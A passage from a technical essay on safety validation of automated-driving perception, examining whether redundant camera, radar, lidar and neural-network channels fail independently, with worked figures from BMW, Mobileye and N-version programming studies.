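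The formula does not depend on the normal distribution. Developers can also apply it to the combined decision of several channels. 1 − P is then the probability that enough channels are wrong on the same demand, so L/D is a direct limit on joint failures.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is now turning the specification into a full standard. In February 2026 it circulated a draft for voting, listed in a Slovenian catalogue as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026). The draft still has tables of minimum decision probabilities and demand rates, and its list of significant changes does not mention the formula. Another table limits the performance class that engineers may claim after combining two sensors. The project record for IEC's *Safety of machinery* shows that the draft was approved on 15 May 2026 to proceed as a final draft, with the next step due in February 2027.

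### How BMW modelled shared causes

BMW has used this approach for Personal Pilot L3, a system in a car on sale that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes the method. Developers handle software bugs and broken hardware under ISO 26262. They model detection errors separately, much as a hardware fault tree models failing parts, and add up the resulting risk. The paper's examples are simplified, so their numbers are not measurements of BMW's product.

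The overall target is based on the accident rate of human drivers. In one example, accident statistics show 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours of comparable manual driving, a combined rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system must stay below this rate by a chosen safety factor. Each hazardous scenario then receives a share of the resulting limit.

In one scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it does not react, it will certainly crash, and one crash in ten is fatal. The developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so the system may fail to react with a probability of at most

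10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁷

This is the IEC calculation with the probability of a death added. Under ISO 26262, the same hazard gets only ASIL B.

Proving a failure rate of 5×10⁻⁷ per encounter directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. The design in the example therefore uses radar, camera and lidar channels and brakes if at least two of them request it. In 1,000 trials on a test track, one channel never misses the obstacle, another misses it once and the third misses it twice.

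The developers add one failure and two trials to each count so that a perfect record does not produce an estimate of zero. The estimated failure probabilities for the three channels are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two channels fail is about 1.1×10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system as one unit would take about 100,000 successful trials, 100 times as many as each channel had. The estimate of 1.1×10⁻⁵ is still 22 times the permitted value.

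The framework does not simply assume independence. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as rain or the distance at which the radar detects an obstacle. An arrow runs from each quantity to those it directly influences. The joint probability is the product of the probabilities of all the nodes, each calculated for given values of the nodes that point to it:

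f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × f(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Engineers can then estimate each part from a smaller set of data. If rain affects all three channels, they draw an arrow from rain to each channel, and the model represents the channels as getting worse together.

Suppose three channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and one in 10 in rain, and one encounter in 10 happens in rain. Each channel misses about 1.1% overall, and multiplying the three averages gives a joint miss rate of about 1.3 in a million. But splitting the data by weather shows that in rain, all three miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 1,000, so the true overall rate is about 100 in a million, or 77 times as high.

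In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.1×10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the total allowed for all scenarios. The main cause was speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle at shorter distances, even though they used different kinds of sensor, and the car needed more room to stop. The developers then limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

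Every missing arrow in such a network is an assumption of independence. Specialists list possible influences and test them on a track, and the framework's advice is to keep even a weak influence if it affects several channels. But specialists cannot draw an arrow from a cause nobody has thought of, so BMW also monitors its customers' cars and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

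### How many hours a proof takes

Developers could avoid these assumptions by driving the complete system and counting its failures. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance of N hours without a failure is e^(−pN). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, developers need enough hours to make this chance no more than 5%:

N ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

For an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, this takes 300,000 hours, which 1,000 cars could drive in a year at 300 hours each. For 10⁻⁸, the ASIL D limit for hardware, it takes 300 million hours, or 1,000 years for the same fleet. If one failure occurs during those hours, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours.

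Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied this formula to fatal accidents on German roads. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion labelled camera images, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their inputs are rough assumptions. Automatic labelling could reduce the cost, but someone would still have to record the images.

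A good system can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. Suppose developers want to show that a detector misses fewer than one object in 1,000, and it actually misses one in 2,000. About 3,000 trials without a miss would be enough evidence, but this detector has only a 22% chance of passing that test. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives 19,439 trials as the length of a test that provides the same confidence and that this detector would pass 80% of the time.

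In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a failure-free record is weak evidence of reliability by itself. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one half. The same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates in any practical amount of time.

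Strigini has since worked on the same problem for cars with Popov and colleagues, who consider it impractical to rely on trial driving alone before mass deployment. They combine a model of road hazards, based on recordings of human drivers, with the chance that perception overlooks a hazard or detects it late. An accident in their model requires both a hazard and a failure to handle it, so developers can see how much each part of the system contributes to the risk. As with BMW's networks, the result depends on the model's structure as well as the data.

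### Mobileye's case for testing channels separately

Mobileye argues that redundancy makes the problem manageable. According to *True Redundancy*, the company's camera and radar-lidar subsystems each build a complete picture of the surroundings, and it has built development cars that drive on either one alone. Mobileye claims that merging sensor data early requires hundreds of millions of hours of validation data, while separate subsystems need only tens of thousands.

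Mobileye states that separating the subsystems by sensor type makes them more independent, in the sense that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of their separate probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if two independent sensing systems each fail once in 10⁴ hours, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours, less often than its target of once in 10⁷ hours. The paper calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving gives a factor of 2,000.

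A formula from Gottschalk and colleagues confirms Mobileye's estimate of the testing effort if the errors are independent. To show a joint rate of 10⁻⁸, developers need to show 10⁻⁴ for each of two channels. They must do so with 97.5% confidence for each channel to have 95% confidence in both:

N ≥ −ln(0.025) / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 37,000 hours per channel

The total is 74,000 hours, about 4,000 times less than the 300 million hours for a direct test.

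The product also depends on how often the car meets a dangerous obstacle. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10⁴ hours, and their errors are independent. If the car meets an obstacle every hour, each channel misses one in 10,000, and both miss the same one once in 10⁸ hours. If the car meets one only every 100 hours, each channel misses one in 100, and both miss the same one once in 10,000 encounters, or once in 10⁶ hours, which falls short of the 10⁷-hour target.

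Mobileye's argument does not need the safe-fault class, and could not use it, because two failures can defeat its two-channel design, which therefore has order two. A newer Mobileye design adds a "guardian" that checks whether the primary system's output is valid and switches to a fallback if it is not. According to slides from Mobileye, if each of the three parts fails with a probability of at most ε and their failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². This design also has order two, and Mobileye justifies it entirely by the low joint probability of failure.

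Critics have focused on whether redundant systems fail independently. Yoshida of EE Times raised the issue in the headline *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (2018). According to a Forbes article reposted by Smartlab, different systems make different mistakes only up to a point, and true redundancy is perhaps the most questionable part of Mobileye's strategy. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlated errors even between separately trained networks, but tested only simple image-recognition tasks.

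*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper by Mobileye's researchers, assumes a weaker condition than independence, under which the joint failure probability may be up to c times the product of the individual probabilities. It discusses fog and rain as causes that different sensors can share. If c is 1,000, two channels that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ fail together with a probability of up to 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁸ if they were independent. The argument therefore works only if developers can show that c is small.

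### What separate tests leave out

Testing each channel separately puts only a weak limit on the joint failure rate. If each channel fails at most 10⁻⁴ times per hour, the joint failure rate is also at most 10⁻⁴ per hour, because the channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails. This limit is 10,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and separate tests cannot establish a tighter one without an assumption about independence.

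A shared weakness could go unnoticed. Suppose some rare condition makes both channels fail together once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. Even if developers run both channels over the same 37,000 hours of recordings, there is about a 69% chance that the condition never causes a failure. Both channels could pass their tests, and the developers would multiply their failure rates and get a joint rate that is too low.

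Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that developers who want to multiply the failure probabilities of redundant programs must first show that the programs fail independently. At very low failure rates, that takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly, so multiplying no longer saves testing. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* considers a related case, in which one perception system overestimates an obstacle's distance several times in a row. It recommends assuming that one overestimate makes another more likely unless there are strong arguments to the contrary.

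Developers can reduce the amount of testing needed by testing all the channels together in the conditions most likely to make them fail together. Suppose joint failures occur only in dense fog at night, which makes up one hour in 10,000. An overall rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour then corresponds to 10⁻⁴ per hour in those conditions, and 30,000 hours of testing in them would be enough. This is much more practical than 300 million hours of ordinary driving, and it measures joint failures instead of inferring them. The weak point is the assumption that the channels never fail together in other conditions. Engineers can support this assumption with knowledge of the sensors and with tests in other conditions, but they cannot prove it to the same standard.

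### Evidence after retraining

Like a proven-in-use record, these test hours apply to one version of the software. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to validate the whole system again. Even 300 million hours of driving would therefore not count toward validating the next update.

According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, separate subsystems let the company validate updates to each one on a much smaller set of data. However, retraining one subsystem also changes which of its errors coincide with the other's. Suppose a camera subsystem misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the lidar subsystem misses 5 of those 100. After retraining, the camera subsystem misses only 50, but the lidar subsystem misses 20 of those 50. A car that needs only one subsystem to detect a pedestrian now misses 20 instead of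 5, but a test of the camera subsystem alone would show only that its misses had halved.

Recordings make the joint test easier to repeat. BMW's developers save the raw sensor data from their track experiments and run each new software version on it instead of repeating the experiments. If the recordings include data from every sensor at the same moment, developers can also see which misses coincide.

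Developers who repeatedly see validation results may start to tune the software to the validation recordings, so *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends restricting their access to that data. Developers also cannot use recordings from older sensors to predict how well a new generation will perform. When BMW changes its sensors, it needs a fleet with the new ones to collect data. It also needs new track tests for situations too rare to meet on the road.

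## Whether three channels are enough if they are independent

The most favourable case for Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal is one where a developer could prove that the errors of the camera, radar and lidar channels are independent. Even then, whether three channels are enough depends on the voting rule and on how often each channel is wrong.

### Counting the channels that must be wrong

Suppose the car brakes when at least k of its n channels report a pedestrian. To keep the example simple, each channel answers only yes or no, and the voter never fails. The car misses a needed braking if fewer than k channels detect the pedestrian, which takes at least n − k + 1 misses. It brakes without cause if k channels give a false alarm at the same time:

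misses needed for a missed braking = n − k + 1

false alarms needed for a false braking = k

These two orders always add up to n + 1. With three channels the total is 4, so they cannot both be 3. Both can be 3 only if the total is at least 6, which requires at least five channels.

As an illustration, assume that each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 1% of scenes without one, independently of the others:

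| Reports needed to brake | Order of a missed braking | Order of a false braking | Missed brakings per million pedestrians | False brakings per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 29,701 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 298 | 298 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 29,701 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 592 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

If three channels decide by majority vote, two faulty channels are enough to cause either a missed pedestrian or a false alarm, so neither can count as a safe fault. If any one channel can trigger the brakes, the safe-fault argument could cover missed pedestrians, which require all three channels to fail, but not false alarms, which require only one.

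The order does not determine the rate either. The rules "1 of 3" and "3 of 5" both have order three for missed braking, but the five-channel car misses ten times as many pedestrians because any of ten trios of channels can cause the miss.

No rule for counting votes, even one that weights them, can avoid the limit of n + 1. Let a be the smallest number of channels that can trigger the brakes. Any a − 1 channels are then too few, so the car does not brake if the other n − a + 1 channels miss the pedestrian. The sum of a and n − a + 1 is always n + 1. A rule that also uses the networks' confidence, or compares several images in a row, might do better, but developers would have to justify it with error rates because counting channels would no longer be enough.

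Morikawa and Matsubara do not specify a voting rule, although the order depends on it. If one channel shuts itself off after detecting a fault, as they require, the majority vote is left with two working channels, and the orders for missed braking and false braking add up to 3. If the voter still needs two reports to brake, one miss prevents braking. If it now needs only one, one false alarm triggers the brakes.

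Mobileye's paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* treats two kinds of error separately. A "miss" is a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as harmless, and a "ghost" is a harmless situation that it classifies as dangerous. The system follows the majority of its three subsystems, so two wrong subsystems can cause either error.

A real voter can also fail. In *Pattern-based Modeling of High-Performance Computing Resilience* (2017), the reliability formula for redundant programs includes the probability that the voter cannot select the right answer even though at least two programs supply it. Adding channels does not remove this term. The voter is also more complicated if it combines detected objects instead of yes-or-no answers, because it must determine whether two boxes mark the same person.

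*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares voting rules on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The measure is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. One network with one camera scored 0.522. When the same network processed images from five cameras, the score dropped to 0.387 if a detection from one camera was enough and to 0.308 if all five had to agree. The outer cameras were only 60 centimetres from the centre, but objects could appear shifted or hidden in their images.

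Five different networks that shared the central camera scored 0.563 when one detection was enough. When all five had to agree, they scored 0.410, which is worse than the single network. At least one of the five was right in 95.6% of cases, but all five were right in only 62.8%, compared with 80.6% for the single network. The reliability of any voting rule lies between 62.8% and 95.6%, so the choice of rule can determine whether the extra networks help.

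### Three hardware parts and three networks

Assume that three hardware parts each have a constant failure rate of 100 FIT, that they fail independently, and that nobody repairs them during a vehicle life of 10,000 hours. Each part then fails with a probability of about one in a thousand:

10⁻⁷ per hour × 10⁴ hours = 10⁻³

The probability that all three channels fail in the same car is 10⁻⁹, so this would probably never happen in a fleet of a million cars. Engineers divide this probability by the vehicle life to get an hourly rate, as In Compliance Magazine explains. Here the rate is 10⁻¹³ per hour, a hundred-thousandth of the ASIL D limit for hardware.

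Now assume that three ML channels each miss 1% of pedestrians, again independently. The car brakes if any one channel detects the pedestrian, it meets ten pedestrians an hour, and every joint miss counts as a violation of the safety goal. The joint failure rate is:

10 per hour × 0.01³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 1,000 times the ASIL D limit. Over 10,000 hours, the car meets 100,000 pedestrians, and the chance that at least one of them is missed by all three channels is almost 10%. The corresponding figure for the three hardware parts was one in a billion, although both designs have order three.

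If each channel missed only 0.1% of pedestrians, the joint rate would fall to the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Majority voting requires lower miss rates. Each channel could miss only about one pedestrian in 55,000 with three channels, or about one in 2,200 with five.

The ASIL D limit applies to random hardware failures, not to a network's errors, so it is only an analogy. The comparison treats a network's misses as random events with a known rate, which is the assumption most favourable to the safe-fault argument.

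Counting every joint miss is also strict, since many pedestrians never step into the car's path. If only one encounter in 1,000 would end in a collision without automatic braking, channels with a 1% miss rate would meet the limit after all.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimated a similar share for motorway driving from recordings of German traffic. Cars spent about 20% of their time behind a vehicle that was slowing down or that they could hit within five seconds. Failing to detect a vehicle would be dangerous during that time and harmless otherwise, which reduces the risk only fivefold. The reduction may be much larger for pedestrians in a city, but engineers would have to estimate it.

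### How often current detectors miss people

In recent tests, single detectors have usually missed far more than 0.1% of people. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector YOLOv8x on KITTI, a collection of images from German roads. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of those who were largely hidden.

If these rates applied to whole encounters and to three independent channels, all three channels would miss one fully visible pedestrian in 37,000 and one largely hidden pedestrian in 51. At ten encounters an hour, even the rate for fully visible pedestrians would be 27,000 times the ASIL D limit.

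Error rates also depend on where the images were taken. A detector trained on the KITTI dataset had a mean average precision of 0.88 on KITTI images but only 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria. A detector trained on another dataset, CityPersons, scored 0.74 on the Lagos images.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a smaller version of the same detector on 2,693 photographs from COCO, a collection that is not specific to driving. The photographs included people of all sizes, and the detector missed about 36% of these people. Zimmermann et al. then added a monitor that rejects images in which the detector is likely to miss someone. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector still missed 15.5% of the people.

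People close to the car are easier to detect, and missing them matters more. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025, written in 2022), Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained 44 detectors and separately measured how well they found clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, their calculated distance for emergency braking at 30 kilometres per hour. With each detector's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian set low enough, 37 detectors found all 348 of these pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each.

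This is the best evidence that a miss rate of 0.1% might be achievable, but the sample is too small to establish that. A detector that finds all 348 pedestrians in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

The low threshold also caused many false detections. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 "ghost detections" (detections unrelated to any pedestrian) per image, or almost five a second at ten images a second. Many would lie outside the car's path, but a car that brakes whenever any one channel reports a pedestrian could hardly use this setting. Yet with three channels, braking on any one report is the only voting rule that makes missed braking a failure of order three, meaning that all three channels must miss the pedestrian.

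A crude stopping rule can produce a miss rate of zero. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier robot experiment with one participant, in which the system missed no dangers but gave false alarms in 65% of images. The rule used only the person's sideways position and ignored the distance ahead. If the sideways position is accurate, such a rule misses almost nothing but stops the robot far too often.

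Tests of whole vehicles count encounters directly. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026), preliminary tests of 2025 models indicate that automatic braking still has trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In November 2026 the agency proposed giving major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to comply with its braking standard. It also asked for data on false braking and its risks.

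The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) found that marginal and poor ratings were common among the first cargo vans and work pickups it tested, although two vans earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians. A vehicle can fail these tests by braking too late even if it detects the pedestrian, so the ratings do not measure how often ML components miss pedestrians. But they give no reason to assume that these components fail as rarely as hardware does.

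### From images to encounters

Detector tests usually count errors per image, whereas the safety goal concerns whole encounters. A tracking program can make up for a few missed detections because it keeps track of objects detected in earlier images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker loses a stopped car only after the detector misses it in nine images in a row, and five more misses then lead to a crash.

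Successive images look alike, so a detector that misses a man in a dark coat in one image will probably miss him in the next. If the misses were independent, a detector that misses 3% of the time would practically never miss fourteen images in a row. The miss rate per encounter depends on how the misses cluster, which an average over images does not measure.

Oboril and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses an object in 500 of 1,000 images. The misses could form one gap of 500 consecutive images or 100 separate gaps of five, and the average miss rate would be the same. If a car is approaching a pedestrian, the long gap is likely to be fatal, but a tracker might bridge all the short ones.

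The paper's own estimate also depends on the counting method. A lidar detector run on 1.4 hours of recordings had three severe misses, which lasted 17 images in total. Counting every image as a separate miss gives 12.1 misses an hour, while counting each of the three misses once gives 2.1. If 20% of moments are dangerous, the average time between dangerous failures is 0.4 hours by the first count and 2.3 hours by the second. Neither figure describes a real car, because the detector was academic and the calculation assumed worst-case speeds.

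*GateTrace* (2026) counts how often tracking programs miss a person's whole passage in video of crowds rather than traffic. One program missed 8 of 18 passages when the person was hard to see and none of 18 when the person was clearly visible. Counting misses per image would usually have ranked the programs the same way, since the two methods clearly disagreed in only 3 of 56 comparisons. Although a ranking is enough to choose the better detector, a safety calculation needs the actual miss rate.

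Even a low false-alarm rate per image can mean many false alarms an hour. SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false positives per image allows 36 an hour at ten images a second. If three channels each had this rate, and any one of them could trigger the brakes on a single image, the car could brake without cause about 108 times an hour. Developers can require a detection to persist over several images, but this delays braking. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 7 metres while its camera takes five images.

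### Why hardware can do without a limit

ISO 26262 can leave out a failure-rate limit for faults of order three because ordinary hardware has a large margin. Under the same assumptions as before, each of the three parts could fail at a rate of about 4,600 FIT before their joint failures alone reached the ASIL D limit. For comparison, In Compliance Magazine estimates 28 FIT for a chip that drives the motor in a power-steering system.

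The theory of redundant software also depends on rare failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Avizienis's reliability model for programs that vote on a result. In this model, the probability that a majority fails falls exponentially with the number of programs if the programs fail independently and each one rarely fails. The safe-fault note explicitly requires only independence. The need for rare failures is easy to overlook because hardware normally meets it.

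Without that condition, independence helps little. If three independent channels each miss 36% of people, as the detector did on COCO, a majority vote still misses about 30%. If each misses 3%, the vote misses 0.26%, and if each misses 0.1%, it misses about three in a million.

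## Whether the errors of different ML components are independent

Three teams working separately can build pedestrian detectors from different images, and all three detectors may still miss the same man in a black coat behind a parked van because he is hard to see. The voting calculations so far assume that errors are independent, so they leave out such cases. The safe-fault rule for faults of order three depends on the same assumption.

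### Why separately built components fail together

Researchers in software reliability have studied this problem since the 1980s. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the independence of failures from physical wear does not carry over directly to design faults. Some engineers had hoped that N-version programming would protect software against bugs as spare parts protect hardware against wear. In this method, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output.

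Eckhardt and Lee explained why the errors of different components may not be independent. In their model, some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the probability that a newly developed component gets the input x wrong. A finished network always gives the same answer to the same image, so this probability is taken over all the networks that a competent team might have produced. θ might be 0.001 for a pedestrian in full view at noon, meaning that one such network in a thousand would miss her, and 0.9 for the man behind the van.

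If three teams work separately, the probability that all three networks miss pedestrian x is θ(x)³. Over all the pedestrians the car meets, the joint miss rate is E[θ³], where E stands for the average. A developer who assumes independence calculates m³ instead, where m = E[θ] is the average miss rate of one network. The difference between θ³ and m³ has two parts:

θ³ − m³ = 3m²(θ − m) + (θ − m)²(θ + 2m)

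The first part averages to zero, because the average of θ is m. The second part can't be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. Therefore

E[θ³] − m³ = E[(θ − m)²(θ + 2m)] ≥ 0

The networks miss the same pedestrian as often as independence predicts only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect. Otherwise, they miss the same pedestrian more often.

The gap can be very large. Suppose 99% of pedestrians are easy, with an error probability of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with an error probability of 0.9. Each network then misses about 1% of pedestrians overall:

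| Networks that all miss the pedestrian | Independence predicts | Difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.73% |

All three networks miss the same pedestrian about 7,300 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Together, the second and third networks detect only about a quarter of the pedestrians the first one misses. When the first network misses a pedestrian, there is a 90% chance that the pedestrian is one of the hard cases, so the other two will probably miss them too. Testing each network separately would not reveal this dependence.

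The earlier example, in which all channels get worse in rain, is a special case because engineers know what makes a pedestrian hard to detect and can split the data by that cause. They can't do this for causes that nobody has identified.

### When diversity can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee's three networks come from similar development processes, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to components that developers deliberately build by different methods. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that components A and B get input x wrong, then

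P(both wrong) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if inputs that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies this equation to AI models that write and check software. He argues that a shared origin, such as the same training data, raises the covariance further because both models then treat the same things as normal.

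If the covariance is negative, two components fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose half of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night. A camera channel misses 10% of pedestrians at night and 0.1% by day. A heat-sensing channel has the opposite rates, because warm surroundings make people harder to detect during the day. Each channel misses about 5% overall, so independence predicts that both miss the same pedestrian 0.26% of the time. If their misses are independent within night and within day, the true figure is 0.01%, about 25 times lower.

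A small group of pedestrians who are hard for both channels to detect can reverse this advantage. If 1% of pedestrians are standing behind parked vans, and each channel misses 90% of those, the joint miss rate rises to 0.82%, more than twice the 0.35% expected if the errors were independent. Without this group, the joint miss rate was 25 times lower than independent errors would give.

Ghanem points out that independence is a property of a pair of components in a particular set of situations. A pair that passes a test for independence on open country roads may fail it on streets full of parked vans.

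### Programs written from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

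Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent.

The result is even more striking for three faults, because three or more programs failed together in 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared errors. One from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with an expected two.

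About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to correct.

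Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covered one small application and concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless.

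Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and produced 69 programs by combining five agent systems, a range of AI models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent.

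Using different programming languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle around three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three programs. About 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and his co-authors take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

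The paper is much weaker evidence for a calculation that assumes independence. Its figures imply that, if the programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests. Voting cut the failures to a third, but it would have cut them to less than a thousandth if the programs had failed independently.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks. Twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

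The average program solved a problem completely 88% of the time. A majority vote among three programs raised this to 90%, which was 43% of the gain possible if their errors had been independent. With five programs, the figures were 91% and 44%. When all three programs came from the same AI model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Prompt style made almost no difference.

Yet the trios from a single model solved more problems than the mixed trios, 92% compared with 90%, possibly because more of the single-model trios came from the best models. Making errors less correlated therefore does not always reduce their number. If a developer replaces a good detector with a worse one that differs more from the others, the errors may become less correlated while the system misses more pedestrians.

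Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues measured this with a score that is zero if failures are independent, and it rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. The score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, so the increase is modest after adjusting for this.

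Both 2026 studies tested generated code, not perception networks. Their numbers do not apply to cars, because a program for a contest problem has an exact specification and a pedestrian detector does not. The studies do show that using different developers, languages and AI models is not enough to make errors independent, even when the task is completely specified.

### Networks trained for the same task

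To measure the effect of separate development directly, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs of animals and machines. The networks in a pair could share or differ in their training data, their architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method for setting their initial weights.

The measure is the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both networks have the same error probability p and their errors have correlation r, then

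P(both wrong) = r × p × (1 − p) + p²

The last column of this table applies the formula to the average error rates in the study:

| Pair of networks | Error correlation | Each network wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters, everything separate | 0.58 | 10.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
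| Photographs, everything separate | 0.65 | 33.7% | 11.4% | 25.9% |

Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation between their errors, while using a different architecture or initialisation barely changed it. But the networks trained on separate data also made more errors, so the rate at which they erred together stayed the same for letters and rose for photographs. This is a problem for Morikawa and Matsubara's diversity condition, which developers can meet by using different models, data and teams with a single camera.

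Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether difficulty alone explained the shared errors. If it did, errors would be independent among equally hard images. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were, and the errors were correlated in every group. Almost all errors coincided on the images where the networks were most certain, and the correlation was still between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least certain. Uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty, but this result suggests that developers can't make errors independent just by sorting images by uncertainty. A voting rule that gives more weight to confident networks would also miss the errors that confident networks share.

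They then trained networks to make different errors by penalizing them when two were wrong together. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty worked best, raising the combined pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point while the correlation stayed at about 0.5.

Larger design differences may reduce the correlation between errors more than an extra layer does. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same small set of photographs. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other methods, such as decision trees. However, some of those methods are poor at recognising images, and the researchers did not try to make any of the models accurate.

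Li and colleagues also conclude that models built on the same foundation model, a large pretrained network that developers adapt to their own tasks, can share weaknesses even when they are adapted with different data. They expect these correlations to grow as more companies rely on the same foundation models and public datasets. Pedestrian detectors from two suppliers could therefore share a weakness even if the suppliers didn't know about each other.

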